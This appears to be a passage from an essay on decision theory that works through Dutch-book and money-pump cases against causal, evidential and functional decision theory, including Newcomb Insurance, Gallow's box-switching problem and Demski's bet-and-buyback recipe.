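Whether a sure loss shows irrationality may also depend on what the agent ultimately cares about. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes this point about agents who violate expected utility theory and pay to bind themselves. If such an agent values certain gambles for their own sake, the payment may serve its ends. If it cares only about outcomes, the payment is a mistake, but the agent can avoid it by sticking to a plan, without changing its preferences. The buyer cares only about money, so he can't defend the fee by saying he values some gambles for their own sake. He could avoid it by sticking to a plan of refusing twice, but CDT never ranks that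 plan first.

### No right answer on Tuesday

Schwarz rejects the buyer's reason for paying, that he expects to take a box on Tuesday. Under Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, the buyer should stay undecided on Tuesday, so on Monday he has no reason to assume that he will take one. If the seller can't predict how his indecision will end, the buyer should keep his 20 cents. If she can, refusing the boxes still seems better to Schwarz than buying one, and a buyer who expects to refuse has no reason to pay to avoid the offer.

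He also considers the view that rationality neither requires nor forbids any option on Tuesday. The buyer should then pay the fee on Monday if, for some reason, he thinks he will buy a box. Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be. The buyer would be protecting himself against a purchase that CDT never recommended, much as anyone might leave their credit card at home before walking past a casino. On this view, CDT doesn't recommend a pair of choices that together guarantee a loss.

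The reply succeeds against the claim that every form of CDT recommends both steps. But even if no option is rational on Tuesday, the buyer will do something, and on Monday he needs to estimate what. Let b be his probability of buying a box in a way the seller can predict with her usual accuracy. He then expects to lose b × $0.25, so he pays the 20-cent fee only if b is above 80 percent. If he thinks he is equally likely to take box 1, take box 2 or refuse, b is two-thirds and he expects to lose about 17 cents, so he would refuse a 20-cent fee but pay a 15-cent one. A theory that recommends no option on Tuesday therefore lowers the fee the seller can charge on Monday, but the fee would fall to zero only if the theory recommended refusing both boxes.

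## Bets and exchanges offered after a predicted choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays on Monday to avoid a predicted choice on Tuesday. In the cases Ahmed and Gallow describe, the agent makes the predicted choice first and then receives an offer whose value depends on what the predictor expected. A CDT agent ignores what its choice reveals about the prediction when making that choice, but uses that information when deciding whether to accept the offer.

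### Betting on the forecast

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* describes Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, which begins with a small Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent is almost certain that the predictor was right.

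| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent already knows what it took when it is offered the bet. If the predictor is right with probability r, betting that she was right has an expected value of r × $25 − (1 − r) × $75, which is positive when r is above 0.75. CDT, EDT and FDT agents all take the bet in that case.

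A myopic CDT agent doesn't think about the bet when it chooses its boxes. If the transparent box is empty, the agent is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, but if it holds even one cent, the agent takes both. It then bets that the predictor was right and ends up with about $25. If it had taken one box and bet that she was wrong, it would have had $75 whatever she predicted.

A sophisticated CDT agent foresees how it will bet. Let q be its probability that she expected one box. Then

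value of one-boxing = $125 × q − $75 × (1 − q) = $200 × q − $75

value of two-boxing = $25

One-boxing is better when q is above one half. An agent that leans towards one box thinks the predictor probably foresaw this, which raises q and makes one-boxing look even better. Leaning towards both boxes lowers q and makes two-boxing look better, so both choices are ratifiable. Schwarz thinks an agent with several stable options should pick the best one, which here is one-boxing, with an expected $125. Other versions of CDT also allow the agent to take both boxes and end up with $25.

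An FDT agent treats the forecast as varying with its decision. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing and betting on the predictor is worth 0.99 × $125 − 0.01 × $75 = $123, and this value approaches $125 as the predictor's accuracy nears 100 percent. The other three plans are worth $75, $25 and −$23, in the order the table lists them. An EDT agent calculates the same values.

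The CDT agent isn't exploited here, since even the myopic one leaves $25 richer. Ahmed uses the case against the dominance argument for two-boxing, which relies on the rule that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. He argues that anything that supports this rule for single choices also supports it for sequences. CDT breaks the sequential rule whichever boxes the agent takes, because betting on the predictor then yields $50 less in each column than making the other choice of boxes and betting against her. Ahmed concludes that the original rule is "completely unmotivated". The FDT agent's plan also breaks the sequential rule, but FDT doesn't rely on causal dominance.

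The post replies that an agent directly controls only its present act, so an agent taking its boxes can't also choose its later bet. It makes the same reply about plans in general. Similarly, two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better if both had kept silent, but this doesn't show that either chose badly, because neither could bring about mutual silence alone.

This defends the rule for single choices, but it makes CDT's advice depend on whether the agent makes its two decisions together. Suppose the agent can also let a fair coin choose the boxes, and the predictor can foresee that the agent will toss the coin but not how it will land. Schwarz finds that if the agent could settle both stages at once, its only stable plan would be to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, for an average of $75. If it decides one stage at a time, it can take one box, bet that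 the predictor was right and get $125, so it should turn down the power to bind its later choice. Schwarz explains that the predictor offers better options to a CDT agent that can't control both stages, because only such an agent can rationally intend to take one box. This is coherent, but an FDT agent takes one box and gets the $125 either way.

### A guaranteed loss of 50 cents

In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) argues that CDT can also lead an agent into a guaranteed loss. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, and that connections any observer can see are irrelevant or invisible from that perspective.

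Psycho Insurance, a case from the last chapter of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, is meant to produce such a loss. An agent may press a button. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to press, and pays $1 if she expected it not to. Afterward, the agent may bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

| | Predictor expected a press | Predictor expected no press |
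|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, but bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

An agent that is more than 75 percent confident in the predictor's accuracy takes the bet. If it has also pressed the button, it loses 50 cents whatever she predicted, although it could have avoided any loss by doing neither.

Let q now be the agent's probability that she expected a press. A myopic CDT agent values pressing at $1 − $2 × q, so it presses if q is below one half. A sophisticated CDT agent knows that it will bet, so it values pressing at −$0.50 and not pressing at $0.50 − $2 × q. It presses if q is above one half. Either agent loses 50 cents if it presses. An FDT agent facing a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time doesn't press, takes the bet and gains 0.99 × $0.50 − 0.01 × $1.50 = $0.48 on average.

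In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that q shouldn't stay fixed while the agent deliberates. An agent that decides not to press will also conclude that the predictor foresaw this. Pressing (worth −$0.50), not pressing ($0.50) and an even balance between them ($0) are then all stable. An agent that picks the best stable option never presses, whatever it believed at first.

How well this works depends on the version of CDT. An agent that follows Skyrms's step-by-step deliberation and starts with q at 0.7 values pressing at −$0.50 and not pressing at −$0.90. It becomes more inclined to press, which raises q further, until it is certain that it will press and lose 50 cents. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) surveys what causalists say when each of two acts would look best once chosen. Arntzenius and Gustafsson side with EDT in such cases, so their agents don't press.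 Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either act. Joyce's answer depends on how likely the agent initially thinks it is to choose each act. Gallow and several others in effect add up what each act would yield under the two forecasts. Both totals are −$1 in Psycho Insurance, so they too allow the agent to press.

Schwarz has a second reply, for causalists who permit any stable choice. Suppose an agent is sure that it will press the button and that the predictor knows this. When the agent considers not pressing, it may imagine still believing that the predictor expected a press, just as a two-boxer who considers taking only the opaque box may imagine knowingly taking an empty box. The agent would then refuse the bet and break even, which is better than losing 50 cents, so pressing wouldn't be stable.

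Schwarz says only that this view is defensible, and it fits poorly with how the agent would probably behave. The agent trusts the predictor because of her record. If it surprised itself by not pressing, it should think it more likely that she had foreseen this than that she had made one of her rare mistakes. A program that updates on its own acts in this way would take the bet, and a good forecast of its behavior would include taking the bet.

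Even so, Psycho Insurance is a poor way to make money. The bookmaker collects 50 cents from each agent that presses and bets, but pays 50 cents to nearly every agent that bets without pressing. She profits only if more than half of her customers press. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller does not face this risk with naive CDT buyers, because they always buy a box.

### Paying to exchange any box

Gallow's case is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on which version of CDT the agent follows. A predictor has filled three boxes according to which one she expected the agent to end up with. She is right 80 percent of the time and makes each of the two possible errors 10 percent of the time.

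| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A holds | $0 | a bill for $100 | $100 |
| Box B holds | $100 | $0 | a bill for $100 |
| Box C holds | a bill for $100 | $100 | $0 |

In the problem Schwarz calls Utility Cycle With Switching, the agent tells an assistant which box it wants. The assistant then offers to exchange that box for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A) for a $60 fee. The agent knows from the start that this offer will come.

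Suppose the agent has asked for A, and let a be its probability that it will keep it. Gallow calculates that

CDT value of keeping A = $70 × a − $70

CDT value of paying for B = $70 × a − $60

If the agent is sure it will keep A, A is worth nothing on average and B is worth $70. If it is sure it will switch, A is worth −$70 and B is worth nothing. Either way, B is worth $70 more, so the agent pays the $60. By symmetry, it would also have paid if it had started with B or C.

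Whichever box the agent ends up with is worth an average of 0.8 × $0 + 0.1 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $0, so the exchange costs the agent $60 on average. If the predictor is infallible, the agent is certain to lose $60. In both cases, it could have had the same box for free by asking for it at the start.

Paying is still the best act once the agent is sure that it will pay, so a causalist can't object that the agent has no stable choice about whether to pay, as they can in the Adversarial Offer. With an infallible predictor, the argument for paying is the same as the argument for two-boxing. An agent deciding between A and B can rule out that the predictor expected C, and paying leaves it $40 better off whether the predictor expected A or B. But asking for A and switching to B leaves it $60 worse off than asking for B and keeping it, whatever the predictor expected.

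An FDT agent treats the forecast as depending on its decision about the exchange, so it values keeping the box at $0 and switching at −$60. It therefore keeps the box it asked for and breaks even on average, as does an EDT agent.

Gallow also describes a CDT agent that pays to change the order in which it is offered three boxes, A, B and C. In the first arrangement, it can take A or go on to choose between B and C. In the second, it can take B or go on to choose between A and C. When the agent compares the boxes two at a time, it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. In the first arrangement, it knows that it will end up with C if it passes up A, so it takes A. In the second, it knows that it will end up with A if it passes up B, so it takes B. Because it prefers B to A, it will pay $60 beforehand to get the second arrangement. It could have had B for free by passing up A in the first arrangement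 and then taking B.

The predictor must be very skilled, because the first choice has no stable answer. As Schwarz points out, the three boxes look alike to the agent, and if it leans towards one, another looks better. If the predictor can't foresee which box the agent will pick, her three possible forecasts are equally likely, each box is worth nothing on average, and the agent should keep its $60. Gallow's case therefore requires her to predict an arbitrary pick, which is hard when the agent is a person but not when it is a program whose code she can run.

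### Later selves as other people

Gallow accepts that CDT requires the $60 payment and defends it by comparing it to a tragedy of the commons. Each herder who shares a pasture gains by adding one more animal, so herders who all act rationally can ruin the pasture together. On Gallow's view, an agent that can't bind its future self is something like a series of separate agents, each facing its own decision at a different time. Because they can't coordinate, their rational choices can predictably lead to ruin.

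Schwarz agrees that a bad result from a sequence of choices doesn't show that any one of them was irrational, but he rejects the comparison to a tragedy of the commons. He argues that no such tragedy can arise among agents who all care only about the group's total good. Herders ruin the pasture because each wants more for himself, while the agent's two selves, like the buyer's on Monday and Tuesday, share a bank balance.

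The agent's earlier and later selves agree about the exchange. Schwarz considers an agent that can decide whether to switch before it picks a box. If an infallible predictor has foreseen both its pick and its decision about switching, then switching is better by $40 whichever decision she foresaw, so a CDT agent would choose in advance to switch. The selves also have nothing left to coordinate at the second stage, because the later one knows which box the earlier one asked for and can keep it. Treating them as two people therefore doesn't explain why they lose the money. The comparison with two prisoners doesn't explain the loss in Newcomb Insurance either, because the agent's selves want the same thing, unlike the prisoners.

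Schwarz argues that the set-up disfavors CDT agents, though more subtly than Newcomb's problem does. If the predictor expects an EDT agent to ask for A, she leaves A empty. If she expects a CDT agent to ask for A, she also expects it to switch to B, so she puts the bill for $100 in A. By the second stage, the CDT agent holds a bill that the EDT agent never received, so it is sensible to pay $60 to get rid of it. Schwarz denies that the CDT agent caused this situation, because the predictor filled the boxes before the agent chose.

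Gallow had already argued that this defense isn't available, and the contents of the boxes support him. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty has taken all the money available. In Gallow's case, one box is always empty, one holds $100 and one holds the bill, and every agent can take any of them for free. A CDT agent that asks for A and switches to B, as the predictor expected, could have had the empty box B for free or the $100 in C. Schwarz concedes that CDT agents don't, strictly speaking, have worse options at the first stage. His explanation justifies paying once the agent holds the bill, but it doesn't justify the whole sequence of choices. The predictor also doesn't penalize CDT as such, since any agent that predictably keeps its first box avoids the loss.

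Gallow points out that resolute choice would also avoid the loss, and that both causalists and evidentialists can adopt it. A CDT agent that resolved to ask for B and keep it would save its $60.

Gallow's other defense is that EDT agents also lose money in some sequences, as the guardian does when he pays to keep Oliver quiet. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the problem is more general. It considers recent charges that EDT and CDT are dynamically inconsistent, meaning roughly that they lead agents to abandon plans they earlier judged best. Under the assumptions about belief behind these charges, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar problem. An updateless agent always carries out the policy it ranked first, so UDT can avoid the problem only by giving up at least one of the postulates.

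### A signaling game that evidential decision theory plays badly

Ahmed has objected to comparing how EDT and CDT agents do in sequences like the guardian's, because the two agents expect to make different choices later and so start with different evidence. Weatherson doubts that the objection is fair, because the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. But he also offers a case that avoids the objection.

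Before the game, a predictor forecasts the agent's policy, meaning what it would announce after heads and after tails, and her forecasts are almost never wrong. A fair coin then lands, and only the agent sees the result. The agent announces "Up" or "Down", and the predictor guesses how the coin landed. If she expected different announcements for heads and tails, she infers the result from the announcement. If she expected the same announcement for both, or if the announcement surprises her, she tosses her own coin to guess. The table gives the agent's payoffs in units of value.

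| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every agent announces "Up", which yields at least 40. After tails, an EDT agent reasons that if it says "Up", the predictor expected this and is guessing at random, so it will get (40 + 28) / 2 = 34 on average. If it says "Down", the predictor expected that and will guess tails, so it will get 44. The EDT agent therefore says "Down" after tails, and gets an average of 42 from 40 after heads and 44 after tails.

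Under Gallow's version of CDT, the agent also considers what each announcement would yield if the predictor had expected the other. If she expected "Down" after tails, saying "Up" would make her guess heads and yield 40. If she expected "Up", saying "Down" would surprise her and yield an average of 22. The totals are 34 + 40 = 74 for "Up" and 44 + 22 = 66 for "Down", so the agent says "Up" after tails as well. The predictor then always guesses at random, and the agent averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

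Weatherson doesn't calculate what an FDT agent would get, but his payoffs are enough to work out what each policy is worth before the toss if the predictor expects that policy.

| Policy | Average after heads | Average after tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Up" | 220 | 34 | 127 |
| "Up" after heads, "Down" after tails | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| "Down" after heads, "Up" after tails | 0 | 28 | 14 |
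| Always "Down" | 0 | 22 | 11 |

An FDT agent always says "Up" and averages 127, the same as an agent that follows Gallow's theory, but for a different reason. The difference appears if the largest payoff is x instead of 400. Always saying "Up" then averages (108 + x) / 4, which is better than 42 only when x is above 60. Agents that follow Gallow's theory or EDT ignore x when the coin lands tails, because x is then no longer a possible payoff. With x at 50, an agent that follows Gallow's theory still says "Up" and averages 39.5, while an FDT agent says "Down" after tails and gets 42.

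FDT avoids Weatherson's result for the same reason that it pays in the counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands tails, the FDT agent accepts 34 instead of 44 because doing so would have earned it an extra 180 on average if the coin had landed heads. Anyone who thinks an agent should stop caring about heads once it has seen tails will object to both choices. An agent that treated the forecast as depending on its decision, but updated on the coin first, would do no better than an EDT agent.

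Weatherson uses the game to argue that a theory's higher average winnings in one problem prove little if a rival does better in another, and that evidentialists can't use such winnings against CDT. He says this argument doesn't count against Levinstein and Soares, whose theory doesn't judge a choice only by what can still happen, though he thinks there are other arguments against their theory. He doesn't present the game as a refutation of EDT, and the EDT agent isn't exploited, because its payoff is never negative.

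### A Dutch book that depends on memory loss

An EDT agent can also lose money for certain in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a sleeper wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and never remembers having woken before. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock found bets that guarantee a loss for a sleeper who, on waking, still gives heads a probability of one half. On each waking, a bookmaker offers her a bet that gains 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. An EDT agent with the same probabilities avoids this loss. She declines the bet because she assumes that she would answer the same way on both wakings, and so counts the loss on tails as 20.

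Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) shows that this way of counting can also cost her money. In his version, the sleeper always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's. Before she falls asleep, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin shows "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin shows "opposite".

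| | Second coin shows grey | Second coin shows "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before sleeping | 22 | −20 |
| Bets on waking | −24 (one bet) | 18 (two bets) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

She takes the first bet because it is worth 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four possible results of the two coins are consistent with this, and in two of those three the second coin shows "opposite". If she accepts the bet now, she has strong evidence that she would also accept it in a black room, because the two situations are symmetrical. Under EDT, accepting is therefore worth (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4. She accepts in both colored rooms and loses 2 for certain.

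She goes wrong because she counts what she would win in a black room but not what she could lose there. A black-room bet loses only when Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, and waking in a white room rules that out. A CDT agent considers only the current bet, which is worth (2/3) × 33 − 24 = −2, and declines it.

Conitzer finds it implausible for an evidentialist to deny that a decision in a white room is evidence about a decision in a black one. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well. He adds that his argument needs only one version of the case in which the two decisions are linked, such as one where a brain examination shows that the room's color does not affect how the sleeper decides. The bookmaker needs no information that the sleeper lacks, since he can sleep and lose his memory when she does.

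Conitzer removes the memory loss by replacing the sleeper with two women who reason alike and share a bank account but can't communicate. One wakes whenever the sleeper would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. If both follow EDT, they accept the same bets and lose 2 for certain. Conitzer is more cautious about calling a pair of agents irrational than a single agent, since rational people in a prisoner's dilemma can also reach a result that both dislike. But a prisoner's dilemma involves conflicting preferences, which the two women don't have. Agents who share a goal can therefore still bring about a certain loss if the theory they follow leads each of them to misjudge her bet.

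Conitzer doesn't discuss FDT, but its recommendation follows from the expected value of each policy before the coins land. Accepting the bet in both colored rooms is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. Accepting it only in a white room is worth (9 + 9 − 24) / 4 = −1.5, as is accepting it only in a black one. An FDT agent therefore takes the first bet, declines the others and gains 1 on average. Like the EDT agent, she recognizes that her decisions in the two rooms are linked, but unlike the EDT agent, she still counts the black-room loss when she sees white walls.

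## A bet sold before the choice and bought back during it

Ahmed and Gallow each had to design special payoffs to make a CDT agent lose money. In 2020 Abram Demski described a method that works for almost any problem in which CDT and EDT value the same act differently. A bookmaker adds two offers, and the agent ends up poorer by a fixed amount whatever it chooses.

### The recipe

Let edt(a) be the expected value of an act a conditional on choosing it, cdt(a) its causal expected value, and U what the agent gets in the original problem. Suppose edt(a) is greater than cdt(a) for some act a.

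1. Just before the decision, the bookmaker offers a bet for a price of 2d. If the agent does a, the bet pays U − cdt(a), and the agent owes the difference if this is negative. If the agent does anything else, the bet is void.
2. The agent isn't choosing between its acts yet, so it values the bet by its ordinary probabilities, at P(a) × (edt(a) − cdt(a)). This is positive, and the agent buys as long as 2d is smaller.
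3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for d. Every act now comes in two versions, with and without the sale.
4. The agent now uses causal values. If it does a, it expects the bet to pay cdt(a) − cdt(a) = 0, and if it does something else, the bet is void. Selling therefore adds d to every act, so the agent sells.

The agent has paid 2d, received d and no longer holds the bet. If cdt(a) is higher than edt(a), the bookmaker reverses the sign of the payments and the result is the same.

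In Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor, consider an agent that thinks it has a 10 percent chance of taking one box. Its probability that the opaque box is full is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. One-boxing is therefore worth $108,000 causally and $990,000 conditionally, and before the choice the bet looks worth

0.1 × ($990,000 − $108,000) = $88,200

A bet this large could change the agent's choice, because an agent holding it prefers one-boxing to two-boxing once its probability that the box is full exceeds 10.9 percent. So the bookmaker divides all the payments by a thousand.

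| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Bet pays $892 | Agent owes $108 |
| Take both boxes | Void | Void |

The bet can now add at most $892 to one-boxing, which is less than two-boxing's $1,000 causal advantage. The agent values the bet at $88.20 in advance, so the bookmaker can charge $80 for it and offer to buy it back for $40. While choosing, the agent values the bet at 0.108 × $892 − 0.892 × $108 = $0, so it sells, losing $40 overall whichever boxes it takes.

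The bookmaker needs to know only the two values and the probability of the act, and he doesn't have to forecast anything. The agent knows these quantities too, so the bookmaker meets Gustafsson's condition that an exploiter must not rely on knowledge the agent lacks.

### An agent that sees the second offer coming

Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. But an agent that knows it will sell the bet back for $40 won't buy it for $80, because it can foresee the $40 loss. For the same reason, a post-sale refund offer failed to extract money from the buyer in the Adversarial Offer.

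Demski's earlier version of the argument gets around this. A CDT agent facing Death is evenly torn between Damascus and Aleppo. As part of choosing a city, it may pay 1 unit for a bet that pays 3 units if it survives. It gives itself an even chance of surviving, so the bet looks worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Once it has chosen, it is sure that Death has foreseen its choice. The bookmaker then offers it 0.5 units for a promise to pay 3 if it survives, and it accepts. The payouts of the two bets cancel, so the agent has lost 0.5 units. It can foresee all this and still buy the first bet, because the bookmaker will make the second offer whether or not it buys the first. In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, posted in January 2019, Demski asked readers how to turn this sketch into a general theorem.

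The same repair works in Newcomb's problem. During the choice, the bookmaker offers $40 to any agent that promises to pay him whatever the bet would pay, including agents that never bought it. The agent foresees that it will accept. By its present probabilities, the promise alone will cost it $88.20 − $40 = $48.20 on average. If it also buys the bet for $80, the bet and the promise cancel and it loses $80 − $40 = $40. It therefore buys the bet, which saves it $8.20 on average. Like the buyer who pays Monday's fee, it accepts a certain loss to protect itself from its own next choice, although it could decline both offers and lose nothing.

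An older argument of this kind concerns belief. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) sets out the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Dutch book against people whose present probabilities conflict with the ones they may have later. For example, a football fan might give his team a 60 percent chance of winning even on days when he will be 90 percent sure of it by kickoff. A bookmaker can buy a bet on the team from him at the low price and sell it back at the high one, with a side bet to cover the days when his confidence doesn't rise. Demski's bookmaker needs no side bet, because the agent sells in every case.

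The fan may be blameless if he knows that excitement will cloud his judgment. A CDT agent doesn't have this excuse, since it regards each of its two valuations as correct for the time it is made. It also learns nothing between the two offers. Demski adds that learning something wouldn't excuse it either, because an agent should not buy a bet that it will want to sell back no matter what it learns.

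One of his readers objected that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for forming beliefs, so the agent never believes that the bet is worth nothing. That is true, but selling the bet is part of the agent's choice, and under CDT the agent chooses by causal values.

### Where the 10 percent comes from

The recipe works only if the agent gives the act some probability. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes will pay nothing for a bet that is void unless it takes only one. The profit also shrinks with the probability. If the agent thinks it has a 1 percent chance of taking one box, it values the scaled-down bet at only $9.70.

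A causalist can use this as a defense. A CDT agent that knows how it reasons knows that it will take both boxes. CDT and EDT then agree about the value of two-boxing and disagree only about one-boxing, which the agent is sure it won't do. Demski grants that his argument doesn't apply to such an agent, but he thinks the defense concedes a lot, because an agent that always knows what it will do can't be evenly torn between Damascus and Aleppo, which is how deliberational causalists describe it. He also doubts that realistic agents have such certainty. Even an agent that is a deterministic program may be unsure of its own output until it has finished computing.

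Alex Mennen raised a sharper objection, which depends on why the agent is unsure. It may be unsure because it explores, meaning that it acts at random on a small fraction of occasions to find out what happens. Otherwise, it chooses to take both boxes and sell the bet. Because the sale is part of that choice, the agent still holds the bet when chance makes it take one box instead. In the example, if the predictor foresees the random acts just as well, the agent pays $80, gets $40 back nine times in ten, and collects $882 on average the remaining one time in ten, for an average profit of $44.20.

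Mennen argues that the agent would keep the bet even if it could decide separately whether to sell it on those occasions. It would then be considering what happens when its intended act fails, which CDT's value for deliberately taking one box doesn't measure. If the agent is unsure only because it expects to learn something before it chooses, what it learns may also change its causal values, so the bookmaker can't count on the bet looking worthless to the agent when he offers to buy it back.

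Demski replied that CDT is a theory of what any agent should do, including one that sometimes explores. For each act, CDT ranks doing it with the sale above doing it without the sale. The exploring agent keeps its money only because it fails to do what CDT recommends in the cases where following CDT would lose it money.

This changes the charge against CDT from losing money to giving bad advice. Causalists can't easily dismiss the new charge, since Lewis held that a decision theory should be able to advise agents who are partly irrational. But Demski has since moved away from Lewis's view. In his 2026 essay *Coherent Care*, he argues that it is unfair to judge a theory by its results in a problem that the agent has false expectations about. He calls a problem calibrated for an agent when the agent's expectations match what happens. The Newcomb example is not calibrated for a CDT agent that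 gives itself a 10 percent chance of taking one box and then takes both every time, so by this standard it is weak evidence against CDT. A fair test needs an agent that is right to be unsure about what it will choose.

### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski uses "CDT" broadly for any theory that values an act by some kind of supposition other than conditioning, and he includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. FDT belongs in the same group. In the Newcomb example, the bookmaker can't exploit an FDT agent, because the agent values one-boxing at $990,000 whether it conditions on the act or uses FDT's own kind of supposition. But if the predictor knows no more about the agent's leanings than the agent does, the act may give the agent no new evidence about the forecast. An FDT agent that still treats the forecast as depending on its decision will then get different values from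 the two methods, and the bookmaker can exploit the difference.

FDT and EDT also seem to disagree about the case of a lesion that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, while EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Demski considers the puzzle badly posed. A woman who follows CDT, and knows it, expects to smoke with or without the lesion, so she can't treat her own smoking as a sign of it. A woman who follows EDT already has evidence of the lesion from her craving, and smoking would add none. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defense. In both cases the causal and conditional values agree, so there is no bet to sell.

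In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski tried to repair the puzzle. A factory makes two kinds of robot in equal numbers. One kind gains 10 from smoking and the other loses 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Each robot destroyed loses 100. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list or inspect their own tastes. The part of a robot that compares options uses its tastes, but the part that holds its beliefs can only infer those tastes from what the robot does.

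A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself an even chance of being on the list. Smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so it smokes. FDT also recommends smoking, since the list doesn't depend on the output of the robot's decision function.

Under EDT the smoke-lovers can't all smoke, because smoking would then be a sure sign of being on the list. They can't all abstain either, because robots would then smoke only through rare random slips, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, and the smoke-lovers would want to smoke. A reader's formula implies that they end up in between, smoking one and a half times as often as the other robots, which smoke only by accident. So they nearly always abstain, giving up 10 units even though abstaining saves none of them from the hunter.

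Before the robots choose, a bookmaker offers each one a bet that pays it 0.50 if it smokes and is on the list, costs it 0.50 if it smokes and isn't on the list, and is void if it abstains. Half of the CDT robots smoke, so each is right to give itself an even chance of smoking. Only smoke-lovers smoke, so each robot values the bet at 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 and will pay 0.20 for it. While choosing, a robot thinks it is equally likely to be on the list or off it, whatever it does. It now values the bet at zero and sells it back for 0.10.

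Every CDT robot loses 0.10, and so does every FDT robot that treats each offer as a separate choice. EDT robots lose nothing to the bookmaker, because they value the bet the same way both times. The inconsistency he exploits is real, but a smoke-lover that follows CDT or FDT still does better, ending up with −90.10, while one that follows EDT nearly always ends up with −100. The bookmaker can exploit a CDT homeowner in the same way if she receives the termite letter and isn't sure she will refuse, even though refusing is correct.

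Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and that the problem may come from their ignorance of their own tastes. If a smoke-lover could inspect its tastes, it would know that it was doomed, and on both methods smoking would be worth −90 and not smoking −100.

A commenter showed that the same ignorance can hurt CDT. In this version no robot minds being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 if the hunter is coming, but leaves it 90 worse off if he isn't. A CDT smoke-lover calculates 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would smoke, so the hunter is certainly coming if it smokes. It therefore smokes and gains 10. Another commenter defended the CDT robot with a story about a magic sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. The commenter argued that someone who can't tell whether he is good or evil would be sensible to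 leave the sword alone.

### Choosing a plan for both offers

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, from January 2019, Demski observed that his Dutch book is essentially an objection to dynamic inconsistency, since the agent undoes its earlier bet at a loss. EDT is dynamically inconsistent in other problems, such as the one with transparent boxes. He asked why this kind of inconsistency should count when the others don't, and thought the objection was a more direct argument for UDT. He later noted that he no longer endorses the direction he proposed there, though he stands by most of the observations.

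Choosing a plan in advance helps against the simplest version of the bookmaker. An FDT robot that plans its answers to both offers together declines them, because buying and then selling costs 0.10 and declining costs nothing. But the robot loses money on average if the bookmaker pays 0.10 to any robot that promises to pay what the bet would pay. The best plan then seems to be to make the promise without buying the bet, because the robot still gives itself an even chance of being on the list if it smokes. Smoke-lovers collect 0.10 and pay out 0.50, while the others keep their 0.10, so the average loss is 0.15. Planning ahead thus replaces a certain loss with an expected one, as it did for policy-CDT.

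So planning ahead doesn't settle how to value the plans. *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* distinguishes a version of UDT that uses conditional probabilities from one that uses logical counterfactuals, and the two can still have the old disagreement. Demski meant his repaired puzzle to show this. He uses "updateless" to mean that the robot picks its policy as soon as it exists, but by then it already has its tastes. An EDT robot therefore still considers smoking just as bad a sign as before.

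The conflict does disappear one step earlier, if an engineer writes a single program for both kinds of robot. Under this program, a robot can smoke only if it likes smoking, buy the bookmaker's bet, and never sell it back. Running the program is no evidence about which kind a robot is, so the program's causal and conditional values are the same. The average is −45 if only the robots that like smoking smoke, compared with −50 if none do, and the bet adds another 0.05, which the bookmaker loses.

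### Why the two values should agree

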